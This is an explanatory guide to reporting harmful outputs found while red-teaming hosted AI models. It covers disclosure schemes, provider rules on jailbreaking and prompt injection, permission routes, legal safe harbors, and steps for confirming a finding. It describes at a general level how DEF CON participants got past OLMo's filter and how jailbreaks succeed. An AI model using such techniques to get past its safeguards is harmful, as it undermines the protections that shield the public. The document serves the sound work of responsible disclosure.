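# Reporting newly found harmful outputs from AI models tested through a provider's API

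## What a policy-violating output is and why reporting one is hard

Companies that run large AI models publish rules about what customers may do with the models and what the models should refuse to produce. A policy-violating output is text, code, an image or an action that a model produces in violation of those rules. People outside the company sometimes obtain such outputs while testing, including some that the company didn't know its model would produce. Software engineers have spent decades working out how to report similar problems in software. Much of their method applies to AI models, though some of it fits poorly.

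### An invented case

Suppose a small testing firm (the evaluator) has agreed with the company behind a language model (the provider) to check how the model handles dangerous requests. The evaluator has no copy of the model and sends requests through a hosted API, an interface to a model that runs on someone else's computers. Here the computers belong to a cloud company that resells access. This work is a form of red teaming, which *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) defines for AI as structured testing for flaws, typically with the developer's collaboration. On the third day, the model returns an answer that sets out, in usable detail, something the provider's rules forbid. The evaluator searches the provider's documentation and the published research and finds no record of anything like it.

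Only the provider can retrain the model. The cloud company has its own customers and may run the model with different filter settings. Rival companies may sell models that would give the same answer. A coordinator, a neutral body that passes a report to every affected party and manages the timing, could warn those companies. The oldest is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The report also concerns the public, which includes the people the answer could hurt and the few who would want it.

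### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability, incident

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys AI reporting channels and offers a common reporting form, defines four terms for what the evaluator might have found.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system |
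| Incident | A real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation |
| Hazard | A set of conditions that may lead to an incident (the safety engineer's word) |
| Vulnerability | A set of conditions that may lead to an incident (the security professional's word, for threats to software) |

The definitions of hazard and vulnerability here differ only in which profession uses each word. The FLARE-AI form separates the two more clearly because it includes a question about whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw.

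The invented answer is plainly a flaw, but it is not an incident under the form's criterion, because it has not harmed people, rights, property or infrastructure. A broader, literal reading might count it as an incident because a policy violation has already happened, but then every successful test would be one too.

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a software vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit *security* policy. Longpre and colleagues base their definition of "flaw" on this one, keeping its structure but extending it to safety and other unwanted effects.

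"Novel" can also mean two things. The evaluator may have found a kind of harmful output that nobody had recorded, or a new way to elicit a known kind. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a participant of each sort at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. "The security engineer" looked for ways past the filter meant to stop harmful answers, so his contribution was new routes to familiar harms. "The policy researcher" asked OLMo for legal advice and easily got it, errors included. The documentation given to participants could be read as supporting that use, so the organisers rewrote it. A separate OLMo document that participants had not received already disclaimed legal advice, so even this finding was new only relative to the documentation they had.

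An outside evaluator has the same problem with a commercial provider, but to a greater degree. CERT/CC warns that some software reports describe problems the vendor already knows about or is fixing, and the reporter usually cannot tell which ones. The evaluator in the invented case can honestly claim only that it found no earlier record.

### How software disclosure works

CERT/CC has coordinated vulnerability disclosure since its founding in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*, and Carnegie Mellon University describes it as the world's first computer security incident response team. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue managed by the MITRE Corporation, followed in 1999 and gives each known software vulnerability its own number. By the mid-2000s, there were also standard names for products, a shared list of types of weakness, and a numerical score for severity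 (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*). Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017) described coordinated disclosure in detail in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. By then the practice was becoming law. The United States now requires its civilian agencies to have a disclosure policy, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act places a similar requirement on software manufacturers.

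Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling the people who can fix a problem, and giving them time to act, before telling the public. A finder discovers the vulnerability. A reporter, often the same person, tells the vendor in private, or goes to a coordinator if the vendor does not answer or there are too many vendors to handle alone. The vendor checks that the report is accurate, ranks it against other reports, and develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch. The parties then publish the problem and the remedy, and the deployers, who run the software, install the patch. CERT/CC reduces the process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what they should do with what they know, and who else needs to know what, and when.

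The steps come in this order because announcing a problem that has no remedy can give attackers an advantage until it is fixed.

In the invented case, the evaluator is both finder and reporter, and the provider is the vendor. The cloud company may be both vendor and deployer, a double role that CERT/CC mentions for cloud services in general. Deploying a fix is easier when the model runs on a few companies' computers, because nobody has to persuade millions of users to install it.

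The old disclosure routine works largely unchanged for some AI findings. Cattell and colleagues cite researchers who got ChatGPT to emit pieces of its training data, told OpenAI privately, waited the customary 90 days, and then published.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

The idea of applying this system to machine learning is older than the current models. In 2021, the Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* asked what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE numbers, and a Stanford working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, recommended applying disclosure policy to attacks on AI systems. Cattell and colleagues went further and set out a whole procedure for faults that are not security faults in the usual sense. In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, Cattell described it as the minimum set of changes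 he thought necessary to reuse the CVE process, and said the changes were mostly untested at that point.

A CVE vulnerability has to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of some component, and a biased or dangerous answer may damage none of these. So Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". *Intent* is the stated purpose of the system, with its intended uses and expected performance. In two of their examples, an image generator is meant to produce pictures that are safe for children and free of demographic bias, and a malware detector is meant to have a false positive rate of 0.001. *Scope* sets the boundaries, and in practice it mainly excludes known problems that the vendor does not mean to fix, or cannot fix, within the next year. Both go into a system card, a public document describing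 the model and its filters.

Under this scheme, which Cattell and colleagues call Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a report consists of sample inputs, the outputs the model should not have given, and an argument that these contradict the card. The vendor checks whether the samples support the argument and then whether the behaviour is in scope and violates the intent. It may reject the report on either ground, or because the samples are statistically skewed. The reporter can then appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential vendor data that the reporter cannot see. The vendor therefore no longer has sole authority over whether a problem counts, which they acknowledge is a significant departure from how CVE numbers are granted now. They consider the main difference from CVE to be that the vendor and panel judge a report against the card for that particular system, whereas CVE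 applies one universal definition of vulnerability.

When a vendor sets the standard its model is judged by, a company that promises little gives outsiders little to report against. Cattell and colleagues note that Mistral's model card for a base model was too sparse for their process to work on. They propose a "common use" clause, which brings a purpose into scope once enough people use the model for it, even if the card doesn't mention it. They do not say how many users are enough. The definition in *FLARE-AI* avoids part of the problem by counting implicit policies as well as written ones, but this creates more argument over what a provider implicitly promised.

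The DEF CON event was the first public trial of the scheme. Participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The event showed that outsiders can produce usable reports if someone coaches them. It is weaker evidence about commercial providers, because the organisers made violations easy to find by giving OLMo deliberately lofty and unachievable claims, which providers have little reason to do. The judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, with volunteers to speak for the participants, so the independent panel remained largely untested.

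### Where a harmful output differs from a software bug

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, describe a disagreement over whether AI flaws need special treatment. One side holds that these flaws exploit rules a model has inferred from data, which traditional security analysis was never designed to cover. The other holds that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it goes through a database or a language model.

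The second view is persuasive for leaks but helps much less with the invented case, where no data leaked, the service stayed up, and the person who asked for the answer received it. The output broke a rule about content, and many companies' policies barely covered such reports when Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI vendors. They found that 36% had no disclosure channel, only 18% mentioned AI risks, and jailbreaks (inputs that make a model give output its safeguards should block) were rarely in scope.

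**Output varies between runs.** Models are probabilistic, and both vendors and users expect some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues compare this to a spam filter, where the vendor learns almost nothing from one missed email but a repeatable way past the filter is worth reporting. At DEF CON, the judges at first rejected single prompts that had produced one bad answer, because a single failure might be due to chance. They then offered $50 for interesting single cases and $500 for systematic ones, and by the end of the first day jailbreaks had become so common that they no longer qualified for the $50. The security engineer complained, built broader demonstrations, and left with $2,350. Requiring evidence of a systematic problem is reasonable for most harms, but perhaps not for all. Cattell and colleagues allow that some outputs are so unacceptable that one occurrence is enough, and they leave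 it to case-by-case judgment which outputs those are.

**A fix is rarely complete.** A software patch can close a particular hole for good, but a provider facing a harmful output may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. Cattell and colleagues warn that a problem solved in one version can return in the next, so they want the evidence kept and the test repeated at intervals. Some fixes leave the model unchanged; after the legal-advice finding, the OLMo team changed the documentation. McGregor and colleagues argue that this substantially reduces the chance of harm by responsible users, but they don't measure the reduction, and a disclaimer would not stop irresponsible users. On the software timetable, publication waits for the remedy, so it's unclear what it should wait for if no complete remedy is coming.

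**Several companies' models may share the flaw.** The same problem arises in software when many products contain the same faulty component, but standard product names help owners check whether they are affected. AI had no equivalent when Cattell and colleagues wrote in 2024. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness, so whoever found the flaw has to tell the other developers. A coordinator can take over some of this work. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes an arrangement in which CERT/CC and a specialist AI team review incoming flaw reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators.

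**The evidence may itself be dangerous.** People who report software flaws also handle hazardous material, since a demonstration of an attack can be used to carry it out. But that attack stops working on a program once it is patched, while correct instructions for causing harm remain correct after the provider has repaired the model. Possessing or submitting sexual images of children, real or synthetic, may be a crime even when they are evidence. It can also take an expert to recognise the danger. The OLMo judges had to work out whether a chemical formula was for a dangerous or illegal substance. In other cases, whether an answer was harmful depended on why the user wanted it or which country's law applied.

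**A hosted model can change without notice.** Cattell and colleagues observed in 2024 that users of hosted models often cannot see which version they are using, and that outsiders cannot reproduce a problem once the provider has fixed it. The parts around the model matter as much. While processing the DEF CON reports, the judges discovered that the filter was set more permissively than they had expected. When it caught a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, whereas a stricter setup would have inserted a guaranteed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants could not see how the filter was set. The evaluator in the invented case, working through a reseller, could likewise mistake a quirk of the reseller's setup for a property of the model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its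 version, the route of access and the user's location. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

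## Getting permission to test a hosted model

The testing firm in the invented case had an agreement with the provider before it sent its first request. Without one, it would have broken the provider's rules almost immediately, because testing whether a model will give a forbidden answer requires asking for one. The provider can also detect the requests, since they arrive on its own or a partner's computers, and close the account.

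### What the rules forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict prompting a model for harmful outputs, as well as any later use of those outputs. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November 2026, forbid customers to use the company's services for "unsolicited safety testing" or for "circumventing our safeguards". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to intentionally bypass guardrails, including by "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs (e.g., jailbreaking or prompt injection)". (Prompt injection means slipping instructions into material that a model reads.) Anthropic's ban applies only "without prior authorization from Anthropic", so the company can give permission for such testing.

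Google's help page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* lists "attempts to circumvent safety protections (e.g. prompt injections)" among the signs of misuse that its automated systems and human reviewers look for. When Google reworded the policy, it announced in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it would allow exceptions for certain educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses. A university's test might qualify for an exception more easily than a commercial firm's.

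OpenAI's wording leaves some cases unclear. The same policy permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", within limits meant to stop customers training rival models, and OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to red-team their own applications. A company that sends hostile prompts to a chatbot it has built on an OpenAI model is following that advice, but one that sends the same prompts directly to the model to look for harmful outputs is probably doing unsolicited safety testing. The policy doesn't define "unsolicited", so anyone testing more than their own product would be wise to ask OpenAI first.

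Providers can write this rule differently. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI developers. Of the seven, only Cohere gave general permission to deliberately stress test its API, provided that testers reported any violating output immediately and used it only to document the result. (Shayne Longpre is also the first author of *FLARE-AI*.)

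### What happens to an account without permission

Anthropic's listed responses to a suspected violation range from a warning, through slower or limited access, to termination. The company adds that a blocked request does not by itself indicate a violation. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) explains that its staff act when an organisation's prompts reach certain "violation rate thresholds". An evaluator is much more likely to reach such a threshold than a business whose customers occasionally make harmful requests, because most of the evaluator's prompts may be violations by design.

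Spreading the prompts over several accounts doesn't solve this, because Anthropic forbids customers to create multiple accounts to avoid detection or to return through another account after a ban. Asking a company not to store the prompts doesn't hide them either. OpenRouter, which resells access to many developers' models, warns on its *Red Teaming* rules page that safety classifiers can flag a prompt while it is still in memory, even for customers with zero data retention.

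It is harder to say how often providers close the accounts of people testing in good faith. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They describe one case, in which an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Unrefunded fees in such cases quickly reach hundreds of dollars. The bans also extended to credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account.

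They withhold most of the other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, and they describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Suspensions did happen, but we can't tell from this how often. Their account of how the rules affect research comes from informal conversations with colleagues who had all gone ahead with safety work, so it misses anyone the rules had deterred entirely. Those colleagues described choosing milder attacks over more dangerous ones, and text over images. Many preferred models such as Meta's Llama, which researchers can download and test without an account that could be suspended.

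In early 2024, the researchers could find an appeals process at only three of the seven developers (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney). OpenAI's 2026 policy still offers an appeal. An appeal helps an evaluator who loses access by mistake, but it helps less when the evaluator's contract lasts two weeks.

### The reseller's permission is separate

In the invented case, the requests pass through a cloud company that has its own contract with the evaluator. Permission from the model's developer does not bind that company, because a business can waive only its own terms. The resellers' published rules are consistent with this ordinary principle of contract.

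OpenRouter bars red-teaming without its own prior approval and warns that unapproved testing may lead to a ban by the model's provider, restrictions on particular models, or loss of the whole account. Approval generally takes five business days and is at OpenRouter's discretion. The company says approval lets it coordinate with providers, so a request to a reseller may partly substitute for a request to the developer. A written answer from the developer is still worth getting. A large cloud company may also enforce its own rules. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* (2025) describes automated classifiers that check for violations of Google's policies by customers of its generative AI services.

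An evaluator with a reseller's approval is still bound by the developer's rules. Anthropic applies its Usage Policy to people who use its Claude models through cloud providers and authorised resellers. OpenAI requires any business to get approval before giving third parties direct access to its models, so an evaluator should also check that the reseller has this approval.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a programme that relaxes some safeguards for security professionals whom Anthropic has vetted. Their approval doesn't automatically apply everywhere they use Claude. An approved customer who uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft must link that cloud account to Anthropic's portal and turn on the access there, and approval for one of the customer's organisations doesn't extend to its others. On Amazon Bedrock, the programme is open only to organisations with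 an exemption from data retention, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of safety flags. Anthropic has to make separate arrangements with each cloud even for its own approved users, so an evaluator shouldn't expect an informal email from the developer to reach a reseller's enforcement team.

### Ways to get permission

Some routes have published terms. The table sets Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) beside other schemes from Anthropic and OpenAI.

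| Route | Who qualifies | What they may test | What the provider offers | What the tester gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's invited bounty | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Universal jailbreaks, using biological questions that Anthropic supplies | A free model alias for authorised red-teaming, and payment for qualifying finds | The right to disclose findings without consent, and control over submitted data |
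| Anthropic's researcher credits | Researchers on safety topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Only what the Usage Policy already allows | Normally $1,000 of API credit | No new right, but enforcement continues as usual |
| Anthropic's exemption for collaborators | People already working closely with an Anthropic employee | Whatever the internal approval covers | A label on the account | Some distance from the company |
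| OpenAI's approved-use exceptions | Specific partners, case by case | The approved use, under the approved conditions | An exception to certain restrictions | Whatever the written terms require |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Vetted security professionals | Computer systems they have authority to test, with Claude's help | Fewer blocks on security work | Privacy: identity checks and, in most cases, data retention |

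**Invited bounties.** In Anthropic's bounty, accepted participants use a model alias, a separate name for reaching a model with the classifiers that Anthropic currently runs on its most advanced one. They must use the alias only for authorised red-teaming. This solves the problem of thresholds, because Anthropic expects hostile traffic there. The permission is narrow, however. If the invented firm had found a bad answer about something other than biology, the bounty wouldn't have covered the work that led to it. OpenAI ran private bounties on biological risks in 2025, with vetted applicants and a non-disclosure agreement.

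**Researcher access.** Anthropic states that a grant for safety research does not include permission to do the research. The grant provides credits for ordinary use of ordinary models, and the enforcement team treats the recipient's account like any other. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month and does not answer the unsuccessful ones. A researcher who wants to try jailbreaks has to go through the bounty or find a collaborator at Anthropic who can start an internal approval.

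The collaborator route begins with an existing friendship, so it is no use to a newcomer. This gives some support to an earlier complaint by Longpre and colleagues, who reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI improved one's chances with its access programmes. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) make the same point in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, in answer to the objection that academics publish a great deal of jailbreak research despite the rules. They reply that much of it comes from labs with direct connections to the companies they assess, and that less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. Neither piece measures the effect of these connections.

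**Contracts.** The invented firm tested under a contract. A contract can cover almost any subject the two sides agree on, which makes it the best fit for a broad test of dangerous requests. OpenAI also keeps a standing network of outside red-teamers. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, OpenAI selects members by application, commissions the work and decides who gets it, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Contracted testers give up independence, because the company under test chooses them and usually has a say in the questions.

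**Government institutes.** Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR, an independent research organisation, among the bodies that have evaluated the company's models. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported giving models to government researchers, who found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques. A government institute has an advantage over a commercial contractor because it doesn't depend on the provider for income. It still needs the provider's cooperation to test a model with more access than customers have, and a private firm can't take this route on its own.

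**Anthropic relaxes some safeguards for users it has vetted.** Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, describes users whose output the real-time classifiers do not restrict. Before granting this access, Anthropic manually checks that the organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and keeps its systems secure. The Cyber Verification Program now does something similar for computer security, in three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier. An organisation can have up to 75 approved users in the middle tier and 25 in the highest. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government.

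A provider may also want proof of a small testing firm's credentials. In the middle tier, for example, a firm without an established accreditation or a public record of finding vulnerabilities must have been registered for at least a year and have at least two testers with offensive-security certificates. It must also provide a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past twelve months.

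The programme lets people use Claude to attack systems that they have authority to attack. It does not give permission to test Claude itself, though an evaluator could easily think it does. Anthropic's Usage Policy still applies in full, including the ban on unauthorised jailbreaking, and safeguards outside computer security remain in place. Work for clients needs a further approval. A harmful answer obtained with safeguards relaxed is also limited as evidence, because it shows what the model can produce but not whether an ordinary customer could have obtained it.

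### Protection from lawsuits and prosecution

Permission to test protects an evaluator from losing their account. Their risk of a lawsuit or criminal charge depends on the law and on what the provider has promised. Most of the published debate about this legal risk concerns the United States, where many of the largest developers are based.

Longpre and colleagues identify two statutes that worry researchers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits over access to a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who bypass technical controls on access to copyrighted works. Companies have used or threatened to use both against security researchers. It is less clear how either applies to someone who types an unusual question into a model, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that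 the legal analysis is complicated. Their main AI example is OpenAI's defence against the *New York Times* copyright suit, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. They don't give a case of an AI developer suing a safety tester.

#### The Justice Department's policy

In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It defines such research as accessing a computer solely for "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability". The tester must also try to avoid harming anyone and use the results mainly to improve security or safety.

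It's unclear how far the 2022 policy helps someone looking for harmful answers. People dispute whether a harmful answer is a security flaw, and if it isn't, the research may fall outside the definition. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, asked the department for guidance on AI. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the 2022 language had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also only covers how federal prosecutors will use their discretion under one statute, so it gives no protection against a civil suit.

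#### The copyright exemption

The US Copyright Office considers exemptions to section 1201 every three years. A petition in the 2024 round asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI, and supporters argued for extending it to research into trustworthiness and safety. Klyman and colleagues report that the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner both backed an exemption. They warn that an exemption alone wouldn't be enough, because researchers would still be subject to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

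In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress rejected the requested exemption on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights. The Register accepted that the research was important, but concluded that the obstacles came from companies' control over their own platforms and not from section 1201. On that reasoning, an exemption would have done little for a researcher with a suspended account, since no copyright rule obliges a company to keep a customer. The refusal didn't establish that all AI testing is lawful under section 1201, so researchers still need legal advice for a test that involves breaking a technical lock.

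#### What Longpre and colleagues proposed

With the law unsettled, Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two voluntary promises. Under a *legal safe harbor*, a company would not sue anyone who does good-faith research under its disclosure rules, would treat the research as authorised access, and would waive the terms of use that forbid it. Under a *technical safe harbor*, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and would restore any it penalised by mistake. Both would cover every kind of output that the usage policy forbids.

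In return, researchers would stay within scope, report promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The paper treats the condition about who judges good faith as the most important. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves. This weakens a company's promise considerably, because the company could withdraw it from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it.

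After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the paper describes the scope as still ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. A few months later, Klyman and colleagues reported that several companies had said they would not change their practices until the government compelled them to. OpenAI's 2026 ban on unsolicited safety testing makes it risky to rely on the 2024 wording without written confirmation that it still applies.

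In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research into technical faults in its websites and systems. The promise excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of answers, and Anthropic decides in its "sole determination" whether a researcher acted in good faith. Yet the same policy welcomes reports of jailbreaks and gives an email address for them. A person can therefore report a harmful answer through an official channel, but the policy doesn't protect them from legal action over how they obtained it.

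Ordinary software companies can go much further. GitHub, the code-hosting company, says that research within its bounty policy is authorised under the main US hacking and copyright statutes. It promises not to pursue civil or criminal action, or notify law enforcement, over accidental or good-faith violations.

#### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

HackerOne (2026) launched a standard promise in January, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to refrain from legal action, and to give limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. The organisation also agrees to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over the authorised work. The promise covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls.

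HackerOne's guidance for customers describes a safe harbor for tests of behaviour particular to AI systems, such as safety bypasses and unintended outputs. It is separate from the older safe harbor for conventional security research, and a company can adopt either one alone. The AI protection should apply by default, without requiring researchers to accept special terms first, and a company should not remove it afterwards because of a disagreement. The company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to established practice. This is close to the legal protection Longpre and colleagues wanted, but the guidance doesn't guarantee that a researcher's account will stay open or name a neutral judge for disputes.

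Adoption also doesn't change the scope of a company's programme, so a company could display the badge and still exclude its main model from testing.

The safe harbor would matter most if the leading model providers adopted it, but neither HackerOne's announcement nor its guidance names an AI developer that has. The announcement lists Anthropic only as a HackerOne customer. Each customer has to switch on the AI safe harbor, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbor is on by default for new programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment at the launch. A provider could have adopted the AI safe harbor since then, or within a private programme, so an evaluator should look for the badge on the programme's page and read the terms beside it.

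### What a company's promise cannot cover

A safe harbor, however generous, commits only the company that offers it and doesn't bind prosecutors. Longpre and colleagues say that their proposal covers only civil liability, and that knowingly asking a model for certain kinds of content, especially images and video, can be a crime in some places whatever the purpose. They recommend that governments provide guidance and, where appropriate, their own safe harbors, which would probably need to be written into statute to give researchers a guarantee.

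Wilful violations of Section 1201 can also be crimes if they are committed for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A testing firm works for money, so it has more reason than a university to ask a lawyer about that clause. The proposal assumes US law, and the rules may differ if the evaluator, the provider or the computers are in another country.

A provider can't promise anything on behalf of third parties either. If a test exposes a stranger's personal data, that person may have a claim. The cloud company could complain that the testing breached its own terms. In both cases the provider could confirm that it authorised the work, which is useful evidence, but the other party could still sue.

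An evaluator who wants to know whether another developer's model gives the same harmful answer must either get that developer's permission to test it or report the finding and let the developer run the check. Anthropic says it will never try to stop researchers reporting similar vulnerabilities to other services, and it asks them to file separate reports, but this does not authorise them to test those services' models.

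### Would misusers claim to be researchers?

Providers have reason to be cautious, because a safety tester's request for weapon instructions can be identical to one from a person who wants the weapon, and anyone can claim to be a researcher. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic lists "exploiting exemptions for trusted users" among the ways an attacker might obtain lasting help from a model. The company considered this unlikely given its other protections, but it still pays outside firms to watch for stolen API keys on sale, especially those of exempt organisations. This suggests it takes the possibility seriously.

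Klyman and colleagues answer that safety testing adds no safety risk. They argue that foreign adversaries will look for the flaws anyway, and that without widespread testing nobody else would know the flaws exist. They add that a safe harbor protects only people who follow strict rules. Longpre and colleagues develop this point, borrowing from an earlier proposal for social media research. Whether someone was protected would be decided afterwards, based on what they did. A person who used the output to cause harm would lose protection, so the law would deter misuse as much as before.

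This argument is persuasive about lawsuits, because someone planning an attack gains little from a promise not to sue that disappears once the plan comes to light. It is much less persuasive about accounts, because a later finding of bad faith doesn't take back dangerous instructions that a model has already given out. Anthropic's report also assumes that a non-expert trying to build such a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. That person would want an account that the provider has agreed not to suspend. So the claim that testing adds no risk is too strong, at least once it extends to the technical safe harbor.

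Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register in advance, giving their affiliation, API key, subject and timetable. When monitoring flags an account, the company would look for a registration and could suspend the account if it found none. If it found one, it would check whether the violations match the plan. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who decides within about 30 days. They also propose letting universities and nonprofits vet researchers and take responsibility for misuse through their keys.

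They expect this to rule out the vast majority of malicious actors. That seems plausible, but they don't test it, and they acknowledge that the trade-offs need more empirical work. One of their criteria is affiliation with a recognised academic or research institution, which independent researchers and new commercial firms may not have, so the scheme could reproduce some of the favouritism it was meant to reduce.

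A company can also protect an account from suspension without lowering the safeguards around the model. In Anthropic's bounty, which works roughly this way, participants test the live classifiers on a separate alias, using questions that Anthropic chose. An impostor could use the program to practise, but Anthropic would know who they were and what they were supposed to be asking. Providers could extend this arrangement to other kinds of harm at much lower risk than giving outsiders an unguarded model. Vetting applicants and reading reports would take staff time, which may be the more practical obstacle.

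### What written permission should name

The agreement should come from someone with authority to waive the provider's terms, which a supportive employee may not have. Anthropic's collaborators, for example, can start an approval, but the exemption exists only once the company has granted it. The list below builds on the details OpenRouter asks for and the registration form that Longpre and colleagues sketched.

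- **Models.** Give each model's name and version, and the route by which the evaluator will reach it. Record whether the safety classifiers will be on, off or adjusted, and whether permission extends to a replacement model if the provider changes versions during the test.
- **Harm categories.** List the parts of the usage policy that the evaluator may try to make the model violate, the kinds of technique allowed, and anything that stays off limits. Material that is illegal to create needs separate legal advice, whatever the provider agrees to.
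- **Accounts.** Identify the organisation, the account numbers and the people who will use them. The provider should mark these accounts in its enforcement system before testing starts. Attach the reseller's own approval if the requests go through one.
- **Dates.** State when testing begins and ends, and whether the evaluator may return later to check a fix. Without that last permission, a retest could be unauthorised testing.
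- **Data handling.** Settle who may store the prompts and outputs, where, for how long, and what the provider may do with them. Participants in Anthropic's bounty agree that it may use and publish their submissions indefinitely, and an evaluator with clients of its own may not be able to accept that.
- **Publication rights.** Say what the evaluator may publish and after how long, and whether it may warn other developers sooner. Check whether confidentiality ends when the provider fixes the problem. In Anthropic's bounty it doesn't.
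- **Legal promises.** Name the laws under which the provider treats the work as authorised and the terms it waives. Say who decides, in a dispute, whether the evaluator acted in good faith.
- **Emergency contact.** Name a person and a deputy whom the evaluator can reach at any hour. They should be able to receive news of a dangerous output securely and get a wrongly suspended account reopened.

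## Confirming a finding and measuring how serious it is

The invented testing firm now has one forbidden answer. That answer alone doesn't show how often the model would give it, whether it is correct, or how much it would help someone with bad intentions. The firm has to find out without producing much more dangerous material than it already has.

Suppose the answer explains how to disable the safety cut-off on a make of industrial boiler. The provider's rules forbid this as help with sabotage. The boiler and its test results are fictional.

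### Stop widening the test

The firm should not ask follow-up questions to fill gaps in the answer, test related subjects, or try to carry out the instructions. This is already a settled rule in software disclosure. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* forbids testing beyond the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, which the US cybersecurity agency wrote for other government bodies, similarly allows exploits only as far as needed to confirm a vulnerability.

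The rule is harder to apply to a model. One demonstration often proves a software vulnerability, but one bad answer from a model may be chance. The firm therefore has to repeat the request, and each repeat may produce another copy of the instructions. A workable limit is to repeat the same request a fixed number of times and send no new ones. If the opening lines are enough to tell compliance from refusal, the firm can also cap the length of most answers, though it will still need a few complete ones for an expert to check.

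Testers often collect too many harmful answers at this point because a report with ten looks more impressive than a report with one. The firm then has more dangerous material to secure, and the extra answers may fall outside its permission. The provider can explore related subjects itself.

### Save the conditions

Before repeating anything, the firm should save:

- the full conversation, including any standing instructions to the model
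- the exact model name and version
- the settings, such as the randomness of the output, the length limit, the reasoning mode and any tools
- the time and time zone
- the access path, including the reseller, the account and the region
- the raw reply, with its request number and any error or filter code.

The firm should immediately record which model family, version and mode it tested. A product name such as Claude covers several of each, as Longpre and colleagues point out, and a hosted model can change without notice.

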